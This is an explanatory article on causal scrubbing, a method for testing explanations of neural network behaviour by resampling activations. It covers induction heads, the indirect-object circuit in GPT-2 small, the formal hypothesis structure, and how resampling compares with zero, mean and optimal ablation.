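# Causal scrubbing: testing explanations of neural networks by resampling activations

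## Checking an explanation of a neural network

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing an explanation of how a neural network produces a given behaviour. Eight researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in 2022. Any such explanation implies that some of the network's internal values do not matter for the behaviour, or matter only in one respect. To test the explanation, a researcher changes those values at random and measures whether the network performs as well as before.

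Causal scrubbing comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. A mechanistic explanation describes the causal steps between a model's input and output, ideally as explicitly as pseudocode. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes this approach from studying only a model's inputs and outputs, scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and searching a model for high-level concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as an intelligible algorithm that is also a faithful simplification of the network. People can judge fairly easily whether an algorithm is intelligible, but they need an experiment to check whether it is faithful, and in 2022 researchers had not agreed on one.

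### Networks, activations and loss

We can draw a neural network's calculation as a graph. Each node is a computation, and each edge carries the result of one computation to another that uses it. We can choose how finely to divide the calculation, so a node may be a single neuron or a whole layer. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each node computes. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the input varies.

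An activation is the value that a part of the network computes on a given input. The same part has different activations on a sentence about cats and a sentence about share prices, so an activation can carry information about the input. Most mechanistic explanations are claims about what that information is.

Loss measures how badly the network does on an example, so lower is better. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Users of causal scrubbing most often set out to explain why a model has a low average loss on some set of examples.

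### Attention heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in a way that much later interpretability work has adopted. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. The vectors then pass through alternating attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them.

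The residual stream at each position is the running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts this total into one score per possible token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and their outputs also add up. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and a favourite object of study, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. At position i, the output of a head is

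output(i) = Σ over j of A(i, j) · W · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j when it computes its output for position i, and W is a fixed matrix. The two factors do separate jobs. A determines where the head takes information from, and W determines what it takes and in what form it passes this on. To find A, the head compares a "query" vector computed at position i with a "key" vector computed at each position j. What it then copies from position j is the "value".

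This additive structure makes it easier to state an explanation precisely. A researcher who believes that only three heads matter for the final answer can write the last residual stream as four terms, one for each of those heads and one for everything else. The terms are not independent, because the inputs to later heads include the outputs of earlier ones. Changing one head's output can therefore change the outputs of many later heads.

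### What a mechanistic explanation claims

The standard small example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If token A is followed by token B in the text and A appears again later, the head raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with such a head will favour "sat on the mat".

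*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. In the example, the position of "sat" then holds the information that the previous token was "cat". The head in the later layer, called the induction head, operates at the second "cat". It attends to the position whose previous token was "cat" and copies the token there, "sat", which raises the logit of "sat". The rule holds for any A and B, so the two heads are running a small algorithm rather than using a stored table of common word pairs. The algorithm needs two layers because the second head depends on the output of the first.

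Interpretability researchers use the term "circuit" for a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour.

The explanation contains several claims. The first head must pass on the identity of the previous token. The second head's keys must depend on that information, while its queries and values come from the tokens at their own positions. The rest of the network must also be unnecessary for this behaviour, though people who give the explanation seldom state this. Any of these claims could be false in a model that still completes the pattern. For example, a model might favour "sat" after "cat" only because the two words often occur together in its training text. To rule out explanations of this kind, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no continuation is more plausible than another.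 The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit.

This definition identifies heads by their behaviour, but it does not establish that the proposed mechanism produces that behaviour, or that these heads account for much of what the model does on ordinary text.

### How researchers checked explanations before causal scrubbing

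By 2022, researchers commonly used ablation, a family of techniques in which they remove or overwrite a component's activation and measure how performance changes. Performance should drop noticeably only if the component matters. But each research group decided for itself what to overwrite, what to replace it with and what to measure. Three influential papers from that year show how much these choices differed.

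Olsson and colleagues wanted to show that induction heads are behind most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They offered six lines of evidence, drawn from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Induction heads form during the same short phase of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. Changes to the architecture that shift the formation of induction heads also shift this improvement. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning. The other three arguments rest on examples of heads that do more abstract kinds of copying, on the plausibility of the mechanism, and on the smooth continuity between small and large models. They rated the evidence as strong and causal for small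 attention-only models, but as correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. Readers have to weigh these six different kinds of argument themselves to judge the explanation.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the prediction usually fails. The third run repeats the second, except that the researchers restore the activation from the first run at a single position and layer. The indirect effect of that activation is the increase in the probability of "Seattle"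 from the second run to the third. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

That is a large amount for one activation among so many, and it supports the claim that the site matters. But it doesn't test the mechanism that Meng and colleagues proposed, in which MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject and attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence. To test that, they instead edited the weights of one MLP layer to insert a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, and checked whether the model's outputs reflected it, on paraphrases as well as on the original wording.

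The third study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined a small sentence-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". The researchers called this task indirect object identification and attributed it to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the activations outside it with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people, and checked whether the remaining heads could still do the task. They left the MLP layers alone, so the explanation covers only attention. They set three criteria: the circuit should perform as well as the full model, contain every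 node the model uses for the task, and contain no irrelevant nodes.

Of the three papers, this one came closest to a general procedure, but the circuit did not pass its hardest tests. One obstacle was redundancy. When the researchers knocked out the heads that normally copy the name, other heads took over, so the ablation changed the mechanism they were trying to measure. Ablation by overwriting the heads outside a circuit also tests only which components matter, not what information the components inside it carry. The 26 heads would have performed the same on their own even if they had solved the task in a different way from the one described. Wang and colleagues ran separate experiments on what each type of head does. They found, for example, that the three main name-copying heads put the name they attend to among their top five output tokens in over 95% of cases. But they did not combine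 these experiments and the test of the whole circuit into one result.

The three papers' results are nearly impossible to compare. One reports differences in loss between positions in a text, another changes in the probability of a single word, and the third mostly differences between the logits of two names. Without a common scale, readers can't tell which explanation is the most complete.

Methods for checking explanations continued to vary after 2022. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey, found that most studies still "employ ad-hoc evaluations" and lack shared theoretical foundations. Researchers also still use the individual techniques. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the three runs of causal tracing to a newer type of language model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revisits the Mary and John example in GPT-2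 small.

### The proposal from Redwood Research

Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and five colleagues, among them Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, published Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety, as a main post with three companion posts. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had also written an earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The group knew the weaknesses of existing practice first-hand, as Shlegeris had co-authored the study of indirect object identification, which the team named as a strong inspiration.

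Chan and colleagues complained mainly that checking explanations did not scale. To judge an interpretability result in 2022, a researcher had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth and then rely on their own judgement. That is feasible for a handful of papers on small models, but much harder with larger models, subtler behaviours and bigger teams. Chan and colleagues wanted something like property-based testing in software engineering, where a programmer states a property that the code should have and a tool generates the test cases. The equivalent for a neural network would be a procedure that derives the experiment from any precisely stated explanation, so that researchers don't have to design a new ablation for each claim.

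Stanford researchers working on causal abstraction had already swapped activations between inputs, calling these swaps interchange interventions. The Redwood team added a rule for deriving the swaps from the explanation. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations could be swapped for those from other inputs without harming the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all of those swaps together, at random, and measures how much of the performance remains.

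In the induction head example, if the earlier head passes on nothing useful except the identity of the previous token, its activation after "cat" can come from a different text, as long as the previous token there is also "cat". A head that the explanation leaves out can take its activation from any text. If the model's predictions get much worse after these replacements, the explanation has missed something the model uses.

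## What a hypothesis states: two graphs and a correspondence

A program can derive these replacements only from an explanation written in a precise form. In Redwood Research's method, the researcher therefore writes down the behaviour to explain and a hypothesis about how the network produces it.

### The behaviour

The behaviour is a single number, the average value of a function f over a dataset D. To explain why a model has a low loss, the researcher includes the correct labels in the dataset and lets f both run the model and compute the loss:

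f(input, label) = loss(model(input), label)

Chan and colleagues point out that the loss calculation is then one more step in f, and the method treats it like any of the model's own layers.

The dataset D also determines what the researcher has to explain. To study induction, they can fill D with prompts of the form "...AB...A", each with the expected completion B. But induction heads also seem to do "soft induction", where seeing AB earlier makes tokens similar to B more likely after tokens similar to A. Whether an explanation has to cover this depends on the examples in D. The function f can also measure something other than loss. For a neuron that detects curves in images, f could measure how well the neuron's activation indicates whether a curve has a particular orientation.

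### The three parts of a hypothesis

A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c):

- G, the model graph, is a graph of computations that implements f.
- I, the interpretation graph, is the simpler graph that the network is supposed to implement.
- c, the correspondence, assigns a node of G to every node of I.

G must be extensionally equal to f, meaning that it gives the same output as f on every input in the domain, though it may compute that output by different steps.

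The correspondence c must be an injective graph homomorphism. This means that c maps different nodes of I to different nodes of G and preserves edges, so if node u feeds into node v in I, then c(u) must feed into c(v) in G. If c didn't preserve edges, a researcher could claim that the network combines two features at a node that receives only one of them. c must also map the input of I to the input of G and the output of I to the output of G. Both graphs accept the same kind of input, so the researcher can evaluate them on the same examples.

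Together, these conditions mean that c picks out a copy of I inside G, made up of complete paths from input to output. The nodes in this copy are the important nodes. G usually has many others, and leaving them out of I amounts to claiming that they carry no information relevant to the behaviour.

A claim of this kind can concern a single edge. For one of their hypotheses about a two-layer language model, Chan and colleagues gave I the same structure as G but left out the edge from the first attention layer to the values of the induction heads. The hypothesis is only that the values do not need information from the first attention layer. It does not specify which features the model computes.

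### A worked example

Redwood Research illustrates the definition with a small network whose input is three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and a true-or-false label y. Nodes A, B and C of the model graph compute something from the numbers. Node D (not the dataset) combines their results, and the output node computes the log loss of node D's answer against y.

The hypothesis is that A tests whether z1 is greater than 3, B tests whether z2 is greater than 3, and node D is true if at least one of the tests succeeds. C and z3 are unimportant. The interpretation graph thus has nodes A′, B′ and D′, which c matches with A, B and D. On four possible inputs, they take these values:

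| Input (z1, z2, z3) | A′: z1 > 3 | B′: z2 > 3 | D′: A′ or B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | true | true | true |
| (8, 0, 4) | true | false | true |
| (2, 7, 1) | false | true | true |
| (1, 2, 9) | false | false | false |

Each column shows which inputs are interchangeable at the matching node of G. A′ has the same value on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the network should do equally well if node A takes its activation from one of these inputs while the rest of the network runs on the other. The hypothesis does not allow the same swap at B. At node D, all inputs except (1, 2, 9) are interchangeable, including (8, 0, 4) and (2, 7, 1), which differ at both A′ and B′.

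C and z3 can take their values from any input, and so can z2 where it feeds into A, because only z1 matters there. z1 does not matter at B, so the same value can be important on one path and unimportant on another. The triple does not specify whether several unimportant values should come from the same replacement input, so the algorithm needs a rule for this.

The interpretation graph describes the rule that the network follows under the hypothesis, and this rule may give the wrong label. For example, it gives false for the input (1, 2, 9). If the label y for that input is true, the hypothesis predicts that the network gets the input wrong too.

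A researcher could also propose a less specific hypothesis about the same network, in which I has a single node that computes "z1 or z2 is greater than 3" directly from the input, and c matches that node with D. The input and output of I are the same as before, but the hypothesis no longer makes any claim about A or B, so it permits no separate replacements there. All else being equal, Chan and colleagues prefer the more specific hypothesis, but they do not define a measure of specificity.

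### What the correspondence leaves open

The correspondence specifies which nodes match, but not how the network encodes a value, so the researcher does not have to know the encoding. The activation at A might be a large number when z1 is greater than 3 and a small one otherwise, or a vector that points in one of two directions.

Informally, the hypothesis is that A represents whether z1 is greater than 3. Causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim, that any two inputs with the same value at A′ are interchangeable at A. If the researcher redefined A′ as "z1 is at most 3" and adjusted D′ to match, the inputs would fall into the same groups and the test would be identical. The groups also stay the same if A detects some other property that always occurs together with z1 being greater than 3 in the dataset. Redwood Research considers this claim strong enough for a meaningful test, but accepts that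 the test will not eliminate every false hypothesis.

The grouping works well for yes-or-no features but poorly for continuous ones, because causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs whose values in I are exactly equal. If A′ gave the value of z1 to many decimal places, perhaps no two inputs in the dataset would have the same value, and the test could not replace anything at A. The method does not allow swaps between inputs with nearly equal values, though a researcher might want them.

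### Rewriting the network

Extensional equality lets the researcher draw G in many different ways. Most hypotheses need some of this freedom because the parts an explanation refers to are seldom the parts in the network's code. Chan and colleagues list several common rewrites.

One way to rewrite G is to duplicate a node. In a two-layer model, the output of the first attention layer feeds into an induction head's queries, keys and values, but under the standard explanation only the keys need it. The researcher therefore gives G three copies of the first layer, one for each use. The copies compute the same thing, but the test can run them on different inputs.

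Sometimes several components compute one feature together. The researcher can merge them into a single node of G, so that their replacement activations always come from the same input, or duplicate the feature's node in I, so that each component gets its own replacement. The second hypothesis is more demanding because separate replacements destroy any correlation between the components beyond the feature itself.

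Chan and colleagues merged many nodes when they studied a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They wrote the last residual stream as the sum of the outputs of three attention heads and a single node for all other terms. The node for a head in the last layer includes all the earlier computation that the head depends on, so several nodes of G contain some of the same early computations.

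A researcher may also believe that only part of an activation vector carries the feature, namely its projection onto some subspace. If a is the activation and Pa its projection, they can write

a = Pa + (a − Pa)

and match only Pa with a node of I. The rest of the vector is then unimportant, and the test can take it from any input.

The most flexible rewrite uses a predicted activation. Suppose the researcher has a function φ that predicts a component's activation from the input x. They write the activation as the prediction plus a residual, the amount by which the prediction is off:

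a(x) = φ(x) + (a(x) − φ(x))

Under the hypothesis, only φ(x) matters. The test keeps it and takes the residual from another input x′, so that the rest of the network receives

φ(x) + (a(x′) − φ(x′))

If the prediction is perfect, the residual is always zero and nothing changes. If φ is always zero, the residual is the whole activation, and the test replaces the component as if it were unimportant. Otherwise, performance drops to the extent that the prediction misses something the network uses. This lets researchers test claims about continuous features, because the residual can come from any input, including inputs where the feature has a different value.

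Chan and colleagues used this rewrite for three first-layer heads in their language model, which mostly attend to copies of the current token. These heads copy information from token embeddings, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current one. But the copies appear in different places in different texts, so an attention pattern from another text would point to the wrong positions. The researchers therefore took φ to be what each head would output if it attended only to the current token, and treated the difference from its real output as unimportant.

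In the comments on Redwood Research's post, a member of the team explained that a researcher could also rewrite a component as the product of two functions, instead of a sum of parts, and test each function separately. The team had not yet needed to do so.

### Two features in one neuron

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Polysemanticity seems to rule out a correspondence that assigns each node of I to a different node of G.

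*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explained polysemanticity as a result of networks representing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. A network can tolerate this interference if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two of them rarely occur together.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly, and the Redwood team used its smallest version to show how causal scrubbing deals with such neurons. The network has to compute

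y = v1·x1² + v2·x2²

where x1 and x2 are independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and v1 and v2 are fixed numbers. It has only one neuron, which squares a weighted sum of the two variables, and a constant e:

ŷ = (w1·x1 + w2·x2)² + e

The loss is the squared difference between y and ŷ. Multiplying out the square gives

ŷ = w1²·x1² + w2²·x2² + 2·w1·w2·x1·x2 + e

The terms in x1² and x2² are useful. The term in x1·x2 is interference, since nothing in y corresponds to it. With the best choice of e, the formula that Scherlis and colleagues derived for the average loss becomes

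(k − 1)·[(w1² − v1)² + (w2² − v2)²] + 4·w1²·w2²

where k, the kurtosis, is the average of x1⁴ (and of x2⁴). It is high for variables that are usually zero and occasionally large. A high k makes it costly to neglect a feature, while the cost of interference, the last term, does not depend on k.

Suppose v1 and v2 are both 1, and each variable is 0 eight times out of nine and otherwise 3 or −3, so k is 9. A neuron that represents only x1 has an average loss of 8. The best neuron represents both variables, with w1² and w2² equal to 0.8, and has an average loss of 3.2. Interference accounts for 2.56 of that loss. It occurs only when both variables are nonzero, on one input in 81, and shifts the output up or down by 14.4. In the general model, features share neurons only if k is greater than 3.

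To explain this neuron, Chan and colleagues use the multiplied-out formula as G. The interpretation graph has one node for x1² and another for x2², and c matches these with the first two terms of the formula. The interference term has no match, so the test takes its value from another input chosen at random. The shifts of 14.4 then mostly disappear from the inputs where both variables are nonzero and appear at random on others. They are as large and frequent as before and uncorrelated with the network's other errors, so the average loss is still 3.2 and the hypothesis passes.

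Chan and colleagues anticipate the objection that splitting a neuron into one part per feature and an unexplained error is empty. They reply that the split expresses their belief that the network represents both variables and tolerates the resulting noise. The hypothesis could also have failed. If another part of the network detected when both variables were nonzero and corrected the output, the correction would no longer match the resampled interference, and the loss would rise. The researcher would then have to add the correction to the hypothesis. Researchers also have to resample the interference term as a whole, because resampling two halves of it separately would make the noise look smaller than it is.

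The same approach works for larger networks, with a copy of the relevant neurons for each feature. The explanation then becomes as large as the network would be if every feature had its own neurons, and Chan and colleagues see no way to avoid this. The researcher also has to know the features beforehand, because causal scrubbing tests a proposed set of features and doesn't find them.

### Does a rewritten graph still describe the network?

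The toy network's neuron computes a weighted sum and then squares it, so separate terms such as w1²·x1² exist only in the rewritten formula. Extensional equality guarantees that G and the network give the same outputs, but not that they share any intermediate steps. A researcher could even replace the network with a table that lists its output for every input. In their draft, Chan and colleagues called this freedom to rewrite the network one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. One reason is that two researchers may rewrite the same network into graphs so different in shape that nobody can combine their hypotheses.

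Researchers who compared causal scrubbing with related methods in 2023 disagreed about how serious this is. One argued that unrestricted rewriting lets people state more hypotheses, but that these no longer make precise claims about the original computation. Another, who had used causal scrubbing, replied that the usual layout of a network has no special status, and that attention heads, for example, are not necessarily the right units for an explanation. On this view, the graph is a tool for breaking the computation into manageable pieces and reasoning about cause and effect, and its exact shape does not matter in itself.

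Every graph involves some choice, since the researcher decides even whether to treat a layer as one node or as twelve heads. But rewrites differ in how closely they follow the network. Splitting the residual stream into the outputs of separate heads gives terms that the network computes, and a researcher can measure or overwrite each one during an ordinary run. The network does not compute the separate squares in the toy model, so a successful test there is better evidence of what the neuron contributes to the output than of how it does so.

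The defender of rewriting agreed that some uses call for restricting it. In one AI safety thought experiment, a network predicts the readings of several sensors guarding a diamond. The researcher wants to find where the network represents whether the diamond is still there, and a useful clue is that all the sensor predictions depend on that one representation. A rewrite that gave each sensor its own copy of the representation would remove this clue.

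## Why activations are resampled rather than zeroed or averaged

To test the claim that a part of the network does not matter for a behaviour, a researcher has to put another value in place of the part's activation. If a(x) is the activation on input x, there are three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces a(x) with the average activation over the dataset D.
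- Resampling ablation replaces a(x) with a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random from D.

Causal scrubbing uses resampling. Redwood Research justified this choice by asking what people mean when they say that a part does not matter.

### Two meanings of "does not matter"

Researchers who make this claim rarely mean that the rest of the network never uses the part's output. If that were true, replacing the output with any value, even an enormous number or NaN ("not a number", which computers return for undefined results), would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In practice, such values would destroy that behaviour.

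Researchers who call a component's output unimportant usually mean that it carries no information about the current input that the behaviour needs. The network may still depend on the output having its usual size or spread. Suppose a head outputs 10 on every input, and a later layer has learned to subtract 10. The head carries no information about the input, but zero ablation shifts the result by 10 and may ruin the prediction. Mean ablation and resampling both keep the output at 10.

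Resampling tests the claim about information directly. Over many runs, the replacement activations have the same distribution as the originals, but they are independent of the input the rest of the network is processing, so they have no connection to the correct prediction.

The result depends on D, because information shared by every input in D survives the replacement. If the next word should be a name in every prompt, an activation from any other prompt can still carry that information. Resampling can then identify the parts of the model that determine which name comes next, but not the parts that determine that the next word should be a name.

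### Where zeros and averages go wrong

Zero and mean ablation delete part of the network, so they test a slightly different network from the one the hypothesis describes. Redwood Research gives three ways this can mislead.

One problem with zeroing or averaging is that the replacement may be unlike any activation the part produces. If a part's activations lie on a ring, their average lies in the empty centre. Training did not shape the network's response to that value, so the response could be anything. Zero has the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value and gives no reason to expect it to be neutral, although its main experiments use zero ablation. Zero is somewhat easier to defend if the network was trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, but researchers seldom know how a network handles dropout internally. The Gaussian noise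 used in causal tracing also takes a model outside its normal range, and it may have no effect if the activations are much larger than the noise.

Deleting a part can also raise or lower the model's error by accident. Suppose a model predicts a number, and fixing an unimportant part at its mean raises every prediction by 1. If the correct answer is 10 and the model normally predicts 12, the error grows from 2 to 3 and the part seems useful. If the model normally predicts 8, the error shrinks from 2 to 1 and the part seems harmful.

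The remaining argument is that zero and mean ablation remove the variation in a module's output. Redwood Research imagines a model with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean activation is zero, both zero and mean ablation make the model switch to M3, so M2 seems irrelevant. With resampling, M2 still produces a plausible output, but for the wrong input, so the model does not switch to M3 and performance drops. Redwood Research concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which was also trained with dropout.

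Removing variation can also lower a model's loss. In the one-neuron network from the previous section, the interference term averages zero, so mean ablation would remove it and lower the loss to 0.64. Resampling instead preserves the loss of 3.2 that the researcher set out to explain.

### Normal activations in abnormal combinations

A resampled activation is a value that its part of the network normally produces, but the rest of the network is running on a different input. Suppose two heads both encode the language of a text, and a later layer works properly as long as they agree, whichever language it is. If the test takes one head's activation from a French text and the other's from a German text, the later layer receives a combination that never occurs in ordinary use. Performance may then fall even though the behaviour being tested does not depend on the information in either head.

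Redwood Research reduces this problem by using the same replacement input for all the unimportant nodes that feed directly into one important node, which preserves the usual correlations between them. Other parts of the graph still receive activations from other inputs. Testing the most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis classifier meant combining up to 51 inputs in a single run. Resampling keeps each replaced activation within its normal range, but the combination of activations across the network may still be one that the network wouldn't normally produce.

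Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from replacing an activation into deletion, the loss of information about the current input, and spoofing, the addition of false information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one or give later layers contradictory signals. For example, if the input is about Mary and John, replacing a head's activation with one from a sentence about Gary and Nora may remove information about Mary and also raise the logit of "Nora".

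Li and Janson want to know how well a model could do without a part, so they try to keep spoofing to a minimum. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss, measured against the original model's predictions. If g(a) is the average loss with the constant a, and A is any random replacement that does not depend on the input, then

E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

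because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Zero, mean and resampling ablation all use replacements of this kind, so none of them can do less damage than optimal ablation. All four delete the same information, and Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

One comparison of the methods covered GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers on the Mary and John task. It also included counterfactual ablation, which takes each activation from a matching sentence with different names. That sentence shares most of its words with the original, so its activations conflict less with the rest of the network.

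| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from the best constant as a share of damage from this replacement (median part) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median part, the best constant did less than a fifth of the damage that resampling did. According to Li and Janson, resampling greatly exaggerates how much the model needs most parts. But causal scrubbing tests whether a part carries relevant information, and damage from spoofing can be evidence that it does. If an activation from the sentence about Nora raises the logit of "Nora", later layers must be reading a name from it, so the hypothesis that the part is unimportant is wrong. Damage can also come from a mere mismatch, as in the French and German example, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two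 cases. Optimal ablation also has a drawback for testing hypotheses, because it removes all variation in the activation and picks the constant that makes the model perform best.

### How much the choice changes a circuit's score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) give the best-known evidence that these choices matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they replaced a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections, and in whether they made the replacement at every position in the text.

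Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John task. The score was the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names when only the circuit was intact, as a percentage of the gap in the full model. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components. Resampling gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised the scores substantially. When connections were replaced using mean ablation and the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, even though this version was closest to the original hypothesis. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%.

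Smaller details also affected the score. It rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean activations, and it was higher when the researchers calculated a percentage for each sentence and averaged those than when they averaged the logit gaps first. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

Miller and colleagues traced one such disagreement to its cause in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the program uses from one of the model's connections is the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, which makes the connection seem necessary, while resampling preserves it and makes the connection seem unnecessary. In earlier tests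 on this model, three automated methods for finding circuits had failed to recover the full circuit. The methods used resampling or an approximation of it, but the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the reference circuit and applied every method to individual connections.

Each answer about the connection is correct for a different question. Miller and colleagues conclude that a researcher cannot define the best circuit for a task without specifying the ablation. They did not test causal scrubbing, which follows every path through the network separately and often takes too much computation for this kind of comparison.

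### Mean ablation since 2025

Many researchers still use mean ablation. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores a circuit by fixing each activation outside the circuit at its mean. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI give the most detailed defence of this practice in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with all other activations fixed at their means. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

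Gao and colleagues were inspired by causal scrubbing but replied to each of Redwood Research's arguments for resampling. They argue that unusual activations outside the circuit matter only if the circuit depends on them, and in that case should hurt performance much more often than help it. They also argue that unpredictable shifts should worsen a circuit's score on average. To guard against lost variation, they also ablated the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance collapsed.

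This defence is reasonable for a circuit that a researcher proposes in advance, but weaker for one found by searching for low loss under mean ablation, because the search can select circuits that happen to benefit from a shift. Ablating the circuit also shows only that the model depends on it, not whether averaging removed noise that normally makes the model worse. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that resampling was "much harder to satisfy than mean ablation", and they acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

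Gao and colleagues also tried taking replacements from paired prompts. In one task, the model has to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Circuits scored well on this test much more easily, but the researchers found them unsatisfying. Counterfactual ablation also avoids conflicting signals by keeping most of the input fixed, so it too risks missing parts of a circuit.

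Other recent comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement matters less when an effect is large. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add 1 to every sum. When the researchers ablated the responsible heads, the model went back to ordinary addition every time, whether they used zeros, means or activations matched to each problem. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads changed performance by about 6%.

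The source of the replacement activations can affect a circuit's size more than its mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of altering a protein model's input, such as masking amino acids or substituting others. The circuits differed in how many components they needed to reach 85% of the model's performance, but their mechanism changed less.

Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time, whichever replacement is used. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different methods identify them in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means and 0.691 with resampling. Ablating heads in combination scored at least 0.941 with every replacement tested. This fits Redwood Research's example, in which resampling reveals that M2 matters but does not reveal M3, because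 the model does not use M3 while M2 is working.

### Matched controls

Resampling also changes an activation by more than averaging does. If ā is the mean activation, and x and x′ are independent draws from the same dataset, then

average of ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖² = 2 · average of ‖ā − a(x)‖²

so a typical change is about √2, or 1.4, times as large. Resampling might therefore do more damage simply because it disturbs the network more.

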